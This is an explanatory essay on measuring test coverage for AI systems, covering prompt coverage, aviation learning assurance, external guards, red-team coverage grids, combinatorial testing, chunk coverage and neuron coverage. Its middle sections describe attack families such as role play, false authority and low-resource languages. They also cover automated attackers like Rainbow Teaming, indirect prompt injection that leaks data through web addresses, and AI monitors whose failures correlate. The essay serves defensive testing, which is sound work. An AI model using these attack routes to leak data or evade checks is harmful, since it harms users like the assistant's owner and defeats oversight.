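Heimdahl and colleagues found no coverage measure for requirements written in ordinary prose. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues (2026) propose one for programs that a language model writes from a prompt. It estimates which of the prompt's requirements the program's tests check.

One of their examples is a prompt for a function that takes two whole numbers, n and m. The function must average the integers from n to m, round the result and convert it to binary, but return −1 if n is greater than m. Two of the three tests use ordinary inputs, and the third uses n = 7 and m = 5, so the answer should be −1. If the generated program leaves out the −1 rule, the two ordinary tests still pass and execute every statement. Statement coverage is then 100 percent without the third test, which looks redundant even though it is the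 only one that exposes the fault.

To detect such a gap from the prompt, the method proceeds as follows:

1. A program splits the prompt into separate requirements.
2. A language model receives the prompt and one test, and has to judge whether the test follows from the requirements. The researchers record how surprised the model is by the answer "yes", meaning how low a probability it gives that answer.
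3. They make the model attend more strongly to one requirement and measure the surprise again.
4. If the surprise falls by more than a set amount, they count that requirement as covered by the test.

In symbols, test T covers requirement R<sub>i</sub> if

H(T | R, with R<sub>i</sub> emphasised) − H(T | R) < τ

where R is the full set of requirements, H is the surprise, and τ is a threshold of zero or slightly below. For example, if emphasis raises the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.75, the surprise (minus the natural logarithm of the probability) falls from 0.51 to 0.29. The difference is −0.22, so a threshold of −0.05 would count the requirement as covered. The prompt coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

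Tambon and colleagues tried this on two collections of programming problems, HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench, with two small open models as judges. Higher prompt coverage was associated with better fault detection, even among test sets of equal size. For sets of three HumanEval+ tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the estimated chance of catching a fault by 39 percentage points with one judge and 15 with the other. On LiveCodeBench the gains were 7 and 9 points, and the benefit shrank as the sets grew.

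They then asked another model to write more tests for faulty programs that the existing tests had missed. In one condition they showed the model which requirements lacked tests, and in the other they showed it which lines of code had not run.

| Collection | Faulty programs | Detected using prompt coverage | Detected using code coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 88 | 43 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68 | 39 | 16 |

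In the code coverage condition, the new tests made 54 of the 88 HumanEval+ programs behave differently from a correct program, but detected only 16 of the faults. In the other 38 cases, no test combined an input that revealed the fault with the right expected answer. This fits the warning in DO-248 about writing tests from the code. Code coverage still had some value, since across the two collections it led to nine faults that prompt coverage missed.

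The results are promising for short programming tasks. Tambon and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not reflect how a model reasons, and they had to tune the threshold on examples. Their three research questions concern code coverage and fault detection, so the results do not show how often a person would agree with the matches.

The study also does not test red-teaming. A red team could borrow the idea by matching its attempts to the sentences of a behaviour specification and listing the sentences that no attempt addressed. But the method counts a requirement as covered after one matching test, so a team could score 100 percent by making one weak attempt against each requirement.

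### Narrowing the use

Carmakers deal with an open-ended world by limiting the conditions in which an automated driving system may operate. They call these conditions the system's operational design domain. The domain might be limited to dry motorways in daylight, at speeds below 60 km/h. The developer then does not need to test the car in snow or at pedestrian crossings, provided the car can detect when it is about to leave the domain and hand over control or stop safely.

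Two international standards build on this idea. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, such as when a camera fails to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. ISO 34502 provides a framework for choosing test scenarios for automated driving on motorways and similar roads. The scenarios cover disturbances in the car's perception, in the traffic around it, and in its control of its own movement. In a typical scenario, another car cuts in, and testers can vary its speed and distance.

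Even on a motorway, then, the list is incomplete. Narrowing the domain reduces the number of missing items and gives the developer somewhere to look for them. Bloomfield and Rushby relate this to a more general technique, in which engineers define a region of operation where the system stays safe and then keep the system within it.

Aircraft makers need this kind of approach for neural networks because structural coverage reveals little about them. Conventional programs choose between branches, so different inputs run different lines. The code that runs a trained network mostly multiplies and adds learned numbers, in the same order whatever the input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can therefore give 100 percent structural coverage. The network's behaviour depends on the learned numbers, which nobody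 can trace individually to requirements.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which its March 2024 guidance defines as planned, systematic work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements, work on data it was not trained on and be robust. Developers describe the operating domain of the whole system, then describe the learned component's domain in more detail. They use the more detailed description to decide what data to collect for training and testing, and what to monitor in service.

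For example, Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Suppose such a network took four inputs: the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind and the distance left to fly. Dividing each range into ten bands gives 10,000 cells, and the developers can count how many contain data. Some combinations never occur in flight, and EASA allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another, so the developers can leave those cells out when they calculate coverage. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA, the American regulator, has a similar expectation, which it calls data completeness, that the data used to build the model must cover the domain of valid input values.

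A complete data set has examples from every part of the domain, but it is representative only if they appear in roughly the proportions that occur in service, which matters for estimating a failure rate. EASA wants developers to consider both completeness and representativeness. MLEAP, a two-year EASA research project, produced a guide to choosing methods for checking both and for handling unusual cases.

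The denominator still depends on how finely the developers divide the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes a method that defined the domain of a collision-avoidance system in more detail than earlier descriptions of the same use. Two teams could both report complete data for that system while measuring against quite different versions of the domain. A network can also fail between two data points in a cell that counts as covered.

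The industry does not yet have a finished standard. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are writing one together, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), report about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a June 2026 publication target. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December, with supporting documents to follow in mid-2027.

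The draft would require developers to set quality criteria for their data, document how they collected and prepared it, and verify that the training, validation and test sets meet their requirements. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that this puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished model. It wants evidence about the model itself, including its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

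Both the draft and EASA's guidance restrict what developers may use a network for. The draft covers only models that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service, and only at Level C or below. EASA likewise said it would not at first accept learned components at Levels A or B, where DO-178C requires decision coverage or MC/DC. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a third issue of the guidance that extends it to other learning techniques and to more autonomous systems.

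Someone deploying a language model can copy part of this approach. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants where the intended domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. These are also good questions for a company putting a chatbot on its website. If the bot only answers questions about parking charges, the company can list the tariffs, languages and usual complaints, and test each of them.

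Restricting a chatbot's purpose does not restrict what people type into it. A car can check its position on a map to tell whether it is on a motorway, but the company may need another language model to tell whether a message is really about parking, and people can mislead that model too. Narrowing the chatbot's purpose therefore supports a claim about ordinary use better than a claim about attack, unless the company also controls the input, such as by replacing the text box with a menu. The aviation draft gives little help with attackers because it leaves out information security.

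Narrowing also gives up some of the generality that makes these models useful. The company that builds the product has to do the narrowing, because the maker of a foundation model can hardly do it for every customer.

### Checking the model from outside

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, start from the rule that engineers of critical systems need a near-complete understanding of how the critical components behave. They consider this infeasible for components that use machine learning. The alternative is to design the system so that its safety does not depend on the component engineers don't understand.

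Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) develop the argument in a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*. They recommend treating the AI as an untrusted black box and checking its behavior from outside while the system runs. The checker, which they call a guard, should preferably be conventional software that engineers can verify thoroughly. The safety claim then concerns the whole system, and the aim is what they call "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI".

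A guard can check a model's answer without using any information about how the model reached it. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to monitoring an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Guards work best where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI model might plan a day's deliveries for 50 vans. A short conventional program can then add up each van's load and each driver's hours, and reject any plan that breaks a limit. An accepted plan may still be poor, but it will not overload a van.

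Anna's email assistant can have a guard too. Suppose that every outgoing email has to pass through a program with one rule: send the message if the recipient is on Anna's approved list (A) or she has confirmed this particular message (B). The decision is "A or B", and three tests give MC/DC:

| Test | On the list (A) | Confirmed by Anna (B) | Message sent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF | True | False | Yes |
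| FT | False | True | Yes |
| FF | False | False | No |

TF and FF show the effect of A, and FT and FF show the effect of B. Engineers can test the rest of the program against its requirements in the same way, and the number of ways to phrase a request no longer matters. If the tests pass and the program is the only way for email to leave, the company has good grounds for this claim:

> The system sends no email to an address that Anna has neither approved nor confirmed.

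Much of the work is making sure that the assistant can't send information out without passing the guard. If the assistant can also open web pages, it can leak Anna's password by putting it in a web address, without sending any email. The engineers have to block or guard that route, and do the same for calendar invitations. The assistant must not be able to change the approved list, and the confirmation has to come from Anna herself. She also needs to read what she confirms, and she may soon stop reading if the system asks her 50 times a day.

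Even a perfect guard of this kind covers only part of the original rule, because a colleague on the approved list can still receive an email that mentions Anna's salary. A conventional program can search outgoing messages for an exact password or something that looks like a card number, but it cannot reliably recognise "she earns a little more than you do" as a disclosure. Judging that sentence requires understanding it, which at present means using another AI model.

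Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this limit. They expect that where AI provides most of a system's function, the checking will often need AI too. The hardest case is a general-purpose model with access to a computer, which people use for programming, research or correspondence. For much of this work, a correct result is hard to specify, and the only test is "know it when I see it". In other cases the output is harmful because it is accurate, as when a model explains how to make a biological weapon.

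A second model can still be useful as a checker. Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that independently developed components make a system more reliable overall, but warn that it is very hard to say by how much, because nobody can simply assume that the failures are independent. Suppose the assistant leaks something in 1 percent of its messages and the checker misses 1 percent of leaks in a general test. If the failures were independent, one message in 10,000 would contain a leak that the checker missed. But the assistant's leaks may be the kind the checker tends to miss. If it misses half of them, the rate rises to one message in 200.

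Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI companies for relying on red-teaming and then correcting the model itself, which they liken to the fox guarding the henhouse. They also argue in their 2025 paper that engineers should stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using them safely. The case for external checks is strong wherever a simple program can recognise the harm. It does not justify giving up on improving the model's own behaviour, because external checks are weakest in open-ended uses, where more depends on what the model does unprompted.

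They also say that AI checkers should be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". To demonstrate that for Anna's assistant, testers would have to give the checker examples of leaks and count the ones it misses. They would first need to list what counts as a leak, including the paraphrases, confirmed guesses and combinations of harmless facts that were hard to list when testing the assistant.

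## Covering the inputs: harms, attack types and system parts

The list of leaks for Anna's assistant covers what must not happen, but an attacker can try to cause each leak in many ways. Someone might ask for her salary outright, pose as the payroll department, write in Turkish, or work up to the question over twenty messages. A red team can track these variations with a coverage grid, where each dimension is something the testers vary, such as the attack type or the language, and each cell is one combination of values.

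### Building the grid

Suppose a team is testing a general-purpose model and chooses four dimensions:

| Dimension | Number of values | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 10 | Fraud, self-harm, weapons, disclosure of private data |
| Attack type | 12 | Plain request, role play, false authority, misspelling, gradual escalation |
| Language | 8 | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili |
| Form of interaction | 3 | Single message, conversation, task with tools |

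Multiplying 10 by 12 by 8 by 3 gives 2,880 cells. The list includes the plain request as a control. If the model gives a harmful answer to it, the team knows that the role play in the next cell wasn't needed to get one.

The harms can come from the developer's own policies, where requirements for the model usually start, or from a published list. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes four families of attack. Prompt-based attacks disguise or reframe a request, for instance as role play. Token-based attacks change the characters, words or language of an existing request. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal numbers to calculate an input, so they need access to those numbers. Infrastructure attacks go through something the model depends on, such as a database it searches. There is good reason to make language a separate dimension, because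 Purpura and colleagues also report that GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little available text, which its safety training had not included.

The team then strikes out cells that cannot occur and records why. For example, gradual escalation takes more than one message, so the team removes the 80 cells that pair it with a single message. The arithmetic below ignores these exclusions. For each remaining cell, a tester writes at least one attack with that cell's four values, runs it and has the answer graded.

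As with the list for Anna's assistant, the report should name whatever the team did not test. For example, if the team's only Swahili speaker left before the tests with tools began, 120 cells are empty and coverage is 96 percent. A reader learns far more from "We ran no tests with tools in Swahili" than from the percentage.

### Covering pairs and triples

If each test takes ten minutes, testing every cell once would take 480 hours. Combinatorial testing takes less time because it covers every combination of a few values instead of every cell.

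Pairwise coverage requires each of the grid's 386 pairs of values to appear in at least one test. A test that attempts fraud through role play, in Hindi, in a conversation covers six of these pairs: fraud with role play, fraud with Hindi, fraud with conversation, role play with Hindi, role play with conversation, and Hindi with conversation.

The two longest lists, harms and attack types, determine the minimum number of tests. Each of the 10 harms must be paired with each of the 12 attack types, and each test covers only one such pair, so the team needs at least 120 tests. That number is also enough here, because the planner can draw a table of 10 harms by 12 attack types, put one test in each square, and rotate the languages and forms of interaction so that all the remaining pairs appear. The 120 tests take 20 hours.

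Covering every triple of values takes at least 10 × 12 × 8 = 960 tests, or 160 hours. These tests must include fraud, role play and Hindi together, a combination that pairwise tests can miss even though they cover each pair within it.

The general measure is t-way coverage, where t is the number of values in each combination. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines it as the proportion of valid t-way combinations that appear in a set. A team can also calculate it for tests it has already chosen by another method, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei explain in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*. *Combinatorial coverage examples*, from the US standards institute NIST, reports that conventionally designed tests for a spacecraft's control software covered 94 percent of pairs, 83 percent of triples and 67 percent of four-way combinations.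 A red team that has labelled its logs by harm, attack type, language and form could publish the same three measures with almost no extra work.

### The evidence from conventional software

Testing pairs or triples of conditions makes sense if most failures depend on no more than two or three conditions occurring together. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) looked for this pattern in 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared the reports with earlier studies.

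One of those studies covered medical device recalls. Of the 109 recalls with enough detail, 97 percent involved flaws that tests of all pairs could have detected, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing all pairs was less successful on the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, where it exposed over 80 percent of some classes of bug but only about half of the bugs in the engine and interface.

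NIST calls the general pattern the interaction rule. If no failure takes more than t factors to trigger, testing every t-way combination is about as good as exhaustive testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs alone is not enough and that even four-way to six-way testing cannot guarantee finding every defect.

Covering every small combination of input values can take far fewer tests than covering every full combination. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a device has 20 inputs with ten possible values each, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations. Covering all pairs of values takes at least 100 tests, and one tool generated a set of 180 that does so. Covering all four-way combinations might take about 20,000 tests.

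They say the argument holds only if the inputs have a small set of separate values and failures don't depend on complex sequences of events. A language model meets neither condition. Testers apply the label "role play" to an unlimited variety of texts, so it isn't a single value in the way that one position of a switch is. A conversation is also a sequence of events, and some attacks work only because of what came earlier in it.

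### Whether the rule holds for language models

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count of how many factors an attack on a language model needs to succeed. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes the few-factor pattern as an assumption of combinatorial testing. Several experiments bear on that assumption, but few involve attacks.

Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, and changed the order of the four answers. Of the 24 possible orders, six are enough to put any three answers in every possible order relative to one another. In four subjects, these six orders identified 78 to 100 percent of the unstable questions that all 23 reorderings identified. This is encouraging, but the comparison did not include six orders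 picked at random, which might have done nearly as well.

The model also sometimes gave different answers to the same question in the same order. A covering set normally includes each combination once, on the assumption that software always gives the same output for the same input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that language models may need several tests per combination, so the 120 tests in the example could easily become 600.

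Wan and Wang (2026) make a stricter comparison in *M³-Test*. They gave four small models 1,500 questions about images, then damaged the image, the question or both. They used five kinds of damage for images and five for questions, each at four strengths, which gives 400 combinations per question. Because they ran all 400, they knew which questions any smaller set of tests would have missed.

The two Qwen models answered some questions correctly when only the image or only the text was damaged. On 26 to 29 percent of those questions, they failed at least one test that combined image and text damage. Testing each factor separately would have missed all these failures. Wan and Wang then compared four methods of choosing 25 combined tests per question. The table gives the percentage of vulnerable questions that each method found.

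| How they chose the 25 tests | BLIP-2 | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 46 | 40 | 43 | 44 |
| To cover all pairs | 51 | 55 | 53 | 57 |
| Heaviest damage first | 61 | 68 | 65 | 68 |
| Where other models had failed | 66 | 79 | 80 | 80 |

Pairwise tests beat random ones on all four models, but they missed 43 to 49 percent of the vulnerable questions. They would have exposed any question that a particular pair of values always caused to fail, so many of the failures needed a more specific combination. Earlier models' failures were the best guide to where to test, except on BLIP-2, where their advantage over heavy damage was too small to be sure of.

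Attacks might behave differently from accidents such as blurred photographs and typing errors. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models with malicious requests. It divided the requests by features such as harm category, politeness, slang, persuasion and spelling errors, which gave 5,600 combinations. Each method had two hours per model. Tests that covered four-way combinations of features found about as many failures as random tests. ASTRAL, an existing tool that works through a smaller grid, beat both on only two of the six models.

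Their own method builds new tests from the ones that came closest to a harmful answer. On average, its tests produced failures at 2.2 times the rate of the best alternative. On these results, a team that mainly wants to find failures should build on its successful tests instead of filling cells evenly.

### Programs that fill the grid

Automated attackers have an opposite weakness, which is that they tend to repeat whatever works. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) reported that attackers trained by trial and error produced test cases with little variety, and rewarded the attacking model for novelty. In the same month, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, used a grid for the same purpose. Theirs has ten harms and ten attack styles, and each of its 100 cells stores the best attack found so far. The program repeats four steps:

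1. It picks a stored attack at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose stored attack is weak.
2. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's harm and style. The program discards the result if it is too close to the original.
3. The target model answers.
4. Another model compares this answer with the one the cell's current attack produced. The attack that drew the more harmful answer keeps the cell.

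An attack that works for one harm often needs only small changes to work for another, so finding an attack for one cell helps to fill the rest. The program did worse when Samvelyan and colleagues made it start from scratch each time or stay within one cell.

After 2,000 rounds, about 92 percent of the stored attacks worked on Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98 percent worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. For the Llama models, this means that the search found a working attack for about 92 cells in 100, not that the models fail on 92 percent of malicious requests. The other eight cells are not evidence of safety, because 2,000 rounds allow an average of only 20 attempts per cell.

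Later methods change what the grid contains or how the program fills it. *RainbowPlus* (2025) builds directly on the original search. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) improves the attacks and also trains the model that writes them. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) gives each cell a readable label for the attack strategy and the text encoding, which helps defenders sort the findings but makes the search space smaller. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with "species", which are groups of attacks with similar text, so there are no empty cells to report.

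ASTRAL aims for balanced coverage rather than the strongest attack in each cell. Its coverage criterion combines harm categories, writing styles and persuasion techniques, and users can add other features such as language (*ASTRAL*, 2025). Outside testers used it on an early version of OpenAI's o3-mini and reported 87 unsafe responses to 10,080 tests (*Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*, 2025). In a smaller comparison of 1,260 tests, almost 12 percent of DeepSeek-R1's responses were unsafe (*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

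A filter outside o3-mini apparently blocked many of the inputs before they reached the model. If customers get the same filter, the tests are fair evidence about the product, but they provide little evidence about the model, even though every cell is full. A team should therefore record for each cell whether the attack reached the part of the system being tested.

### Measuring variety without a grid

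Researchers also measure variety from the texts themselves, because attacks in different cells can be nearly identical and attacks in the same cell can have little in common. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Sorokin and colleagues treated two tests as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.8.

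They also sorted all the failures into clusters and counted how many clusters each method reached. On GPT-5-Chat, the hardest model to break, their breeding method reached 98 percent of clusters and random testing reached 96 percent. On DeepSeek-V3, the breeding method found more failures than random testing but reached fewer clusters, 79 percent compared with 89 percent, because more of its failures were of the same kinds.

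The 98 percent figure is easy to misread because the clusters came only from failures that at least one of the four methods found. The total therefore excludes any kind of failure that all four missed. This type of measure can compare methods but cannot show how much remains to be found.

The number of clusters also tends to rise with the number of failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) found a correlation of 0.864 between a model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and took this as a sign that cluster count measures real diversity. But a team that collects more failures has more to sort into clusters, which may explain part of the correlation. Teams should compare cluster counts from two exercises only after sampling the same number of failures from each.

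### Covering the system around the model

The parts of a system are easier to list than the ways of wording a request. Engineers can list the tools, permissions and connected data sources from the configuration, and an outsider can check that the list is complete.

Anna's assistant takes in text that strangers can write, and it has several ways to send information out. An attacker can put instructions in that text, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. With four ways in and three ways out, there are 12 routes to test. A record of the tests might look like this:

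| Stranger's text arrives in | Assistant sends email | Assistant sends invitation | Assistant opens web address |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email | No leak in 40 attempts | No leak in 40 | Leak on attempt 7 |
| A calendar invitation | No leak in 40 | Not tested | No leak in 40 |
| A shared file | No leak in 40 | No leak in 40 | Leak on attempt 22 |
| A web page | No leak in 40 | Not tested | Leak on attempt 3 |

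All three leaks went out through web addresses, so the company should fix that channel first. Both untested routes end in a calendar invitation. The team can add permissions to the table by testing each route with the action allowed, forbidden, and allowed only after Anna confirms it, which makes 36 combinations.

Even a full table of routes can miss failures that depend on how the assistant carries information from one step to the next. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, describes an agent that replied to the right email thread but took the payment link from a different one. Each step was allowed and came in the right order. Existing benchmarks also left substantial gaps. The audit generated new tests to look for unsafe patterns outside those the benchmarks cover, and its "uncovered rate" for such patterns ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5 across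 five settings, including banking and health, and from 27.8 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3-32B.

Retrieved documents can be counted too. Many assistants answer from a company's own files, which a program has cut into short passages called chunks. When a question comes in, a retriever picks the few chunks closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model. Kim, Pasini and Tonella (2026), in *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage*, measure the share of chunks that the tests have retrieved at least once:

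Chunk Coverage = (different chunks retrieved during the tests) ÷ (all chunks in the collection)

If the collection has 100 chunks and every test question retrieves the same three, coverage is 3 percent, however good the answers are. The measure needs no grader because it records only which chunks the retriever picked.

Kim and colleagues tried it on one collection of hospital records and four of financial documents, retrieving three chunks per question. Even with every question run, coverage reached only 13 to 38 percent. The hospital-record questions included some that another language model had written to target chunks no test had retrieved, but all 1,709 together reached only about 550 of the 2,160 chunks. Some of the rest may be unimportant, such as standard page footers, but a developer can now look at them and decide.

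They also used coverage to choose which question to ask next, preferring questions that retrieved new chunks. This method reached half of the attainable coverage 1.7 times faster than random choice. It also exposed faults earlier in nearly every comparison, and improved the usual measure of early detection by about 10 to 25 percent.

That second result is weaker than it looks because Kim and colleagues counted two failures as one fault if the questions had retrieved nearly the same chunks, so a method that seeks out new chunks will find more "different" faults. They varied the required overlap, with almost no effect on the results, but every version still relied on retrieved chunks.

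Chunk Coverage also does not measure safety, and the study included no attacks. A red team can use it to find the chunks that no test retrieved. If one of these chunks contains a salary table or a planted instruction, the team has not yet seen how the assistant handles it. The team could also calculate coverage separately for each type of user, since a payroll clerk should be able to retrieve the salary table and a client should not.

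### Why a full grid proves so little

Software testers often divide inputs into classes and test one value from each. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes one value can represent the rest of its class. That assumption works for similar parking times but not for prompts. A cell such as "fraud by role play in Hindi" contains an endless number of possible prompts, and if the model fails on half of them, a single test still has a 50% chance of passing.

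In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), Hamlet and Taylor compared testing each class of inputs with random testing that ignores the classes. They concluded that passing tests spread across the classes add little confidence. Dividing up the inputs helps when the classes closely match the faults that testers expect.

The example grid shows why. Suppose the model fails on 20 percent of prompts in one cell and never fails anywhere else. One test in each of the 2,880 cells has a 20 percent chance of finding the problem. The same number of tests chosen at random has an 18 percent chance, so filling every cell is hardly better than random testing. A tester who suspects that cell and tries 20 different prompts in it has a 99 percent chance.

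Testing every cell thoroughly is rarely practical. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate in one cell is below 1 percent, a team needs 299 tests with no failures, or about 861,000 for the whole grid. The tests in each cell would also have to be a random sample of its prompts, and nobody knows how to draw a random sample of all possible role plays.

A grid also contains only the attack types its designers know about. Before anyone thought of trying less common languages on GPT-4, a team could have filled a grid without a language dimension and reported 100 percent coverage. A newly invented thirteenth attack type would add 240 cells to the example grid and lower full coverage to 92 percent.

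Testers can raise the count of covered cells with shallow work, just as they can with a count of requirements. Purpura and colleagues note that crowdsourced attacks often follow a template and add little coverage. Such a template can still fill many cells quickly. The cell labels can also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming puts each attack in the cell that the rewriting model was asked to target, and no separate classifier checks that it belongs there.

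Grading errors can distort the results in every cell. Samvelyan and colleagues found that two people agreed 83 percent of the time on whether a response was unsafe, and GPT-4 agreed with people 81 percent of the time. If a grader is less reliable in Swahili than in English, the Swahili cells may look safer only because the grader missed harmful answers.

The best reply to these objections is that an empty cell shows for certain that nobody tried that combination, which a reader cannot work out from an attack success rate. This is useful even though one clean test in a cell proves almost nothing about the other prompts there. Aircraft engineers also use structural coverage to find what their tests have missed.

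This reply justifies publishing the grid but not quoting its percentage as a measure of safety. It also suggests how to divide a limited number of tests. In the example, a team with time for 1,000 tests could use 120 to cover every pair, which would reveal missing translators, broken tools and cells that nobody knows how to fill. It could use the other 880 where those tests came close to failing, where earlier models failed, or where a failure would do the most damage. The published grid should show the number of attempts in each cell. A call centre in Nairobi that is thinking of buying the model could then see zeros in the Swahili cells with tools and ask for those tests before it signs.

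## Covering the model's internals

A coverage grid describes what testers send to a model. Aircraft engineers also measure which parts of a program's code their tests run, and since 2017 researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks. A single test can run all of a network's code, so *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed counting the neurons that tests activate.

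### Counting neurons

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes numbers from other neurons, multiplies them by weights that the network learned in training, and passes on a single number, its activation. Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test:

Neuron coverage = (neurons above the threshold on at least one test) ÷ (all neurons)

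The formula in their paper counts a neuron as covered only if every test activates it, but their algorithm counts it as soon as one test does. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes the measure as the neural-network version of statement coverage.

Pei and colleagues also built a program that searches for tests. They ran it on 15 networks, three for each of five data sets, including photographs, driving video and malware. The program starts from an input on which all three networks agree and changes it in small steps, trying to make one network disagree with the others and to activate a neuron that no earlier test has activated. If the networks disagree, at least one must be wrong, so nobody has to supply the right answer. In one case, a driving network steered left at a bend but turned right, into the guard rail, when the same picture was slightly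 darker.

The program found thousands of such errors, and its tests had 34.4 percent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. But it also searched directly for disagreement, so the errors are weak evidence that coverage helped. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors.

### Finer ways of counting

By 2021, most work on testing neural networks used neuron coverage or one of its variants, according to *RobOT* (2021). The variants count different things, but Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a general formula for them:

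coverage(f, D) = (1 ÷ |U|) × Σ φ(f(u, D)), summed over every unit u in U

Here f is the network, D is the set of tests and U is the list of units to cover. For each unit u, the tester records a measurement f(u, D) while the tests run, and the rule φ turns it into a score. For plain neuron coverage, each unit is one neuron, and φ gives 1 if the neuron's highest activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.

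The choice of units and rule matters a great deal. Suppose a layer has four neurons and two tests produce these activations:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Test 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The same two tests get very different results:

- Plain neuron coverage with a threshold of 0.5 is 75 percent, because neurons 1, 3 and 4 exceed it.
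- K-multisection neuron coverage divides the range of activations that each neuron showed on the training data into k sections, and counts the sections that the tests reach. If every range is 0 to 1 and k is 4, the tests reach 7 of 16 sections, or 44 percent.
- Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that were among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. If k is 1, coverage is 25 percent, because neuron 1 is the most active both times.
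- NLC, short for neural coverage, measures how much the activations in a layer vary from test to test and how far they vary together. It adds up the absolute values of the neurons' variances and covariances, which here gives 0.42. This isn't a share of anything, so there is no 100 percent to aim for.

Ren and colleagues treat NLC as one of the two most advanced criteria. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) critically reviews the paper that introduced NLC.

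Other researchers adapted MC/DC, the strictest of the aircraft criteria. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) describes a tool called DeepCover, whose criteria treat neurons in one layer as conditions and neurons in the next as decisions. One criterion requires a pair of tests between which only one neuron in the earlier layer changes sign and a neuron in the next layer also changes sign. Two real inputs will rarely differ in the sign of only one neuron, because a layer can have thousands of them, whereas a decision in aircraft software usually has one or two conditions. Checking every pair of tests is also slow, and Ren and colleagues left this criterion out of their experiments because it required too much computation.

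### Why a neuron is not a branch

When tests miss a line of aircraft software, an engineer can ask which requirement the line serves. Individual neurons have no written requirements, and Pei and colleagues note that one cannot always match a neuron to a particular task. So a tester who learns that a neuron never exceeded the threshold doesn't know whether a test is missing, what that test would look like, or whether the neuron matters.

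Neuron coverage also depends on the threshold chosen for counting a neuron as active, because activation is a matter of degree, whereas a line of code either runs or doesn't. Ren and colleagues measured neuron coverage of Llama-2, a language model from Meta, on ordinary test inputs for classification tasks. It was 97 percent with a threshold of 0.25, 60 percent with 0.5 and 37 percent with 0.75.

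The most serious difficulty is that a network can fail even when the tests have covered every neuron involved in the failure. Pei and colleagues describe a small network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. The network mistakes a clown's red nose for a car, but random tests are unlikely to include a clown. A picture of an ordinary face and a picture of a red car are enough to cover both neurons, so the tests can reach full coverage of the two without including a clown.

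A language model may use every neuron it needs for a harmful answer while giving harmless ones. For example, writing a polite payment reminder and explaining how banks check a customer's identity may already use every neuron the model needs to write a convincing phishing email.

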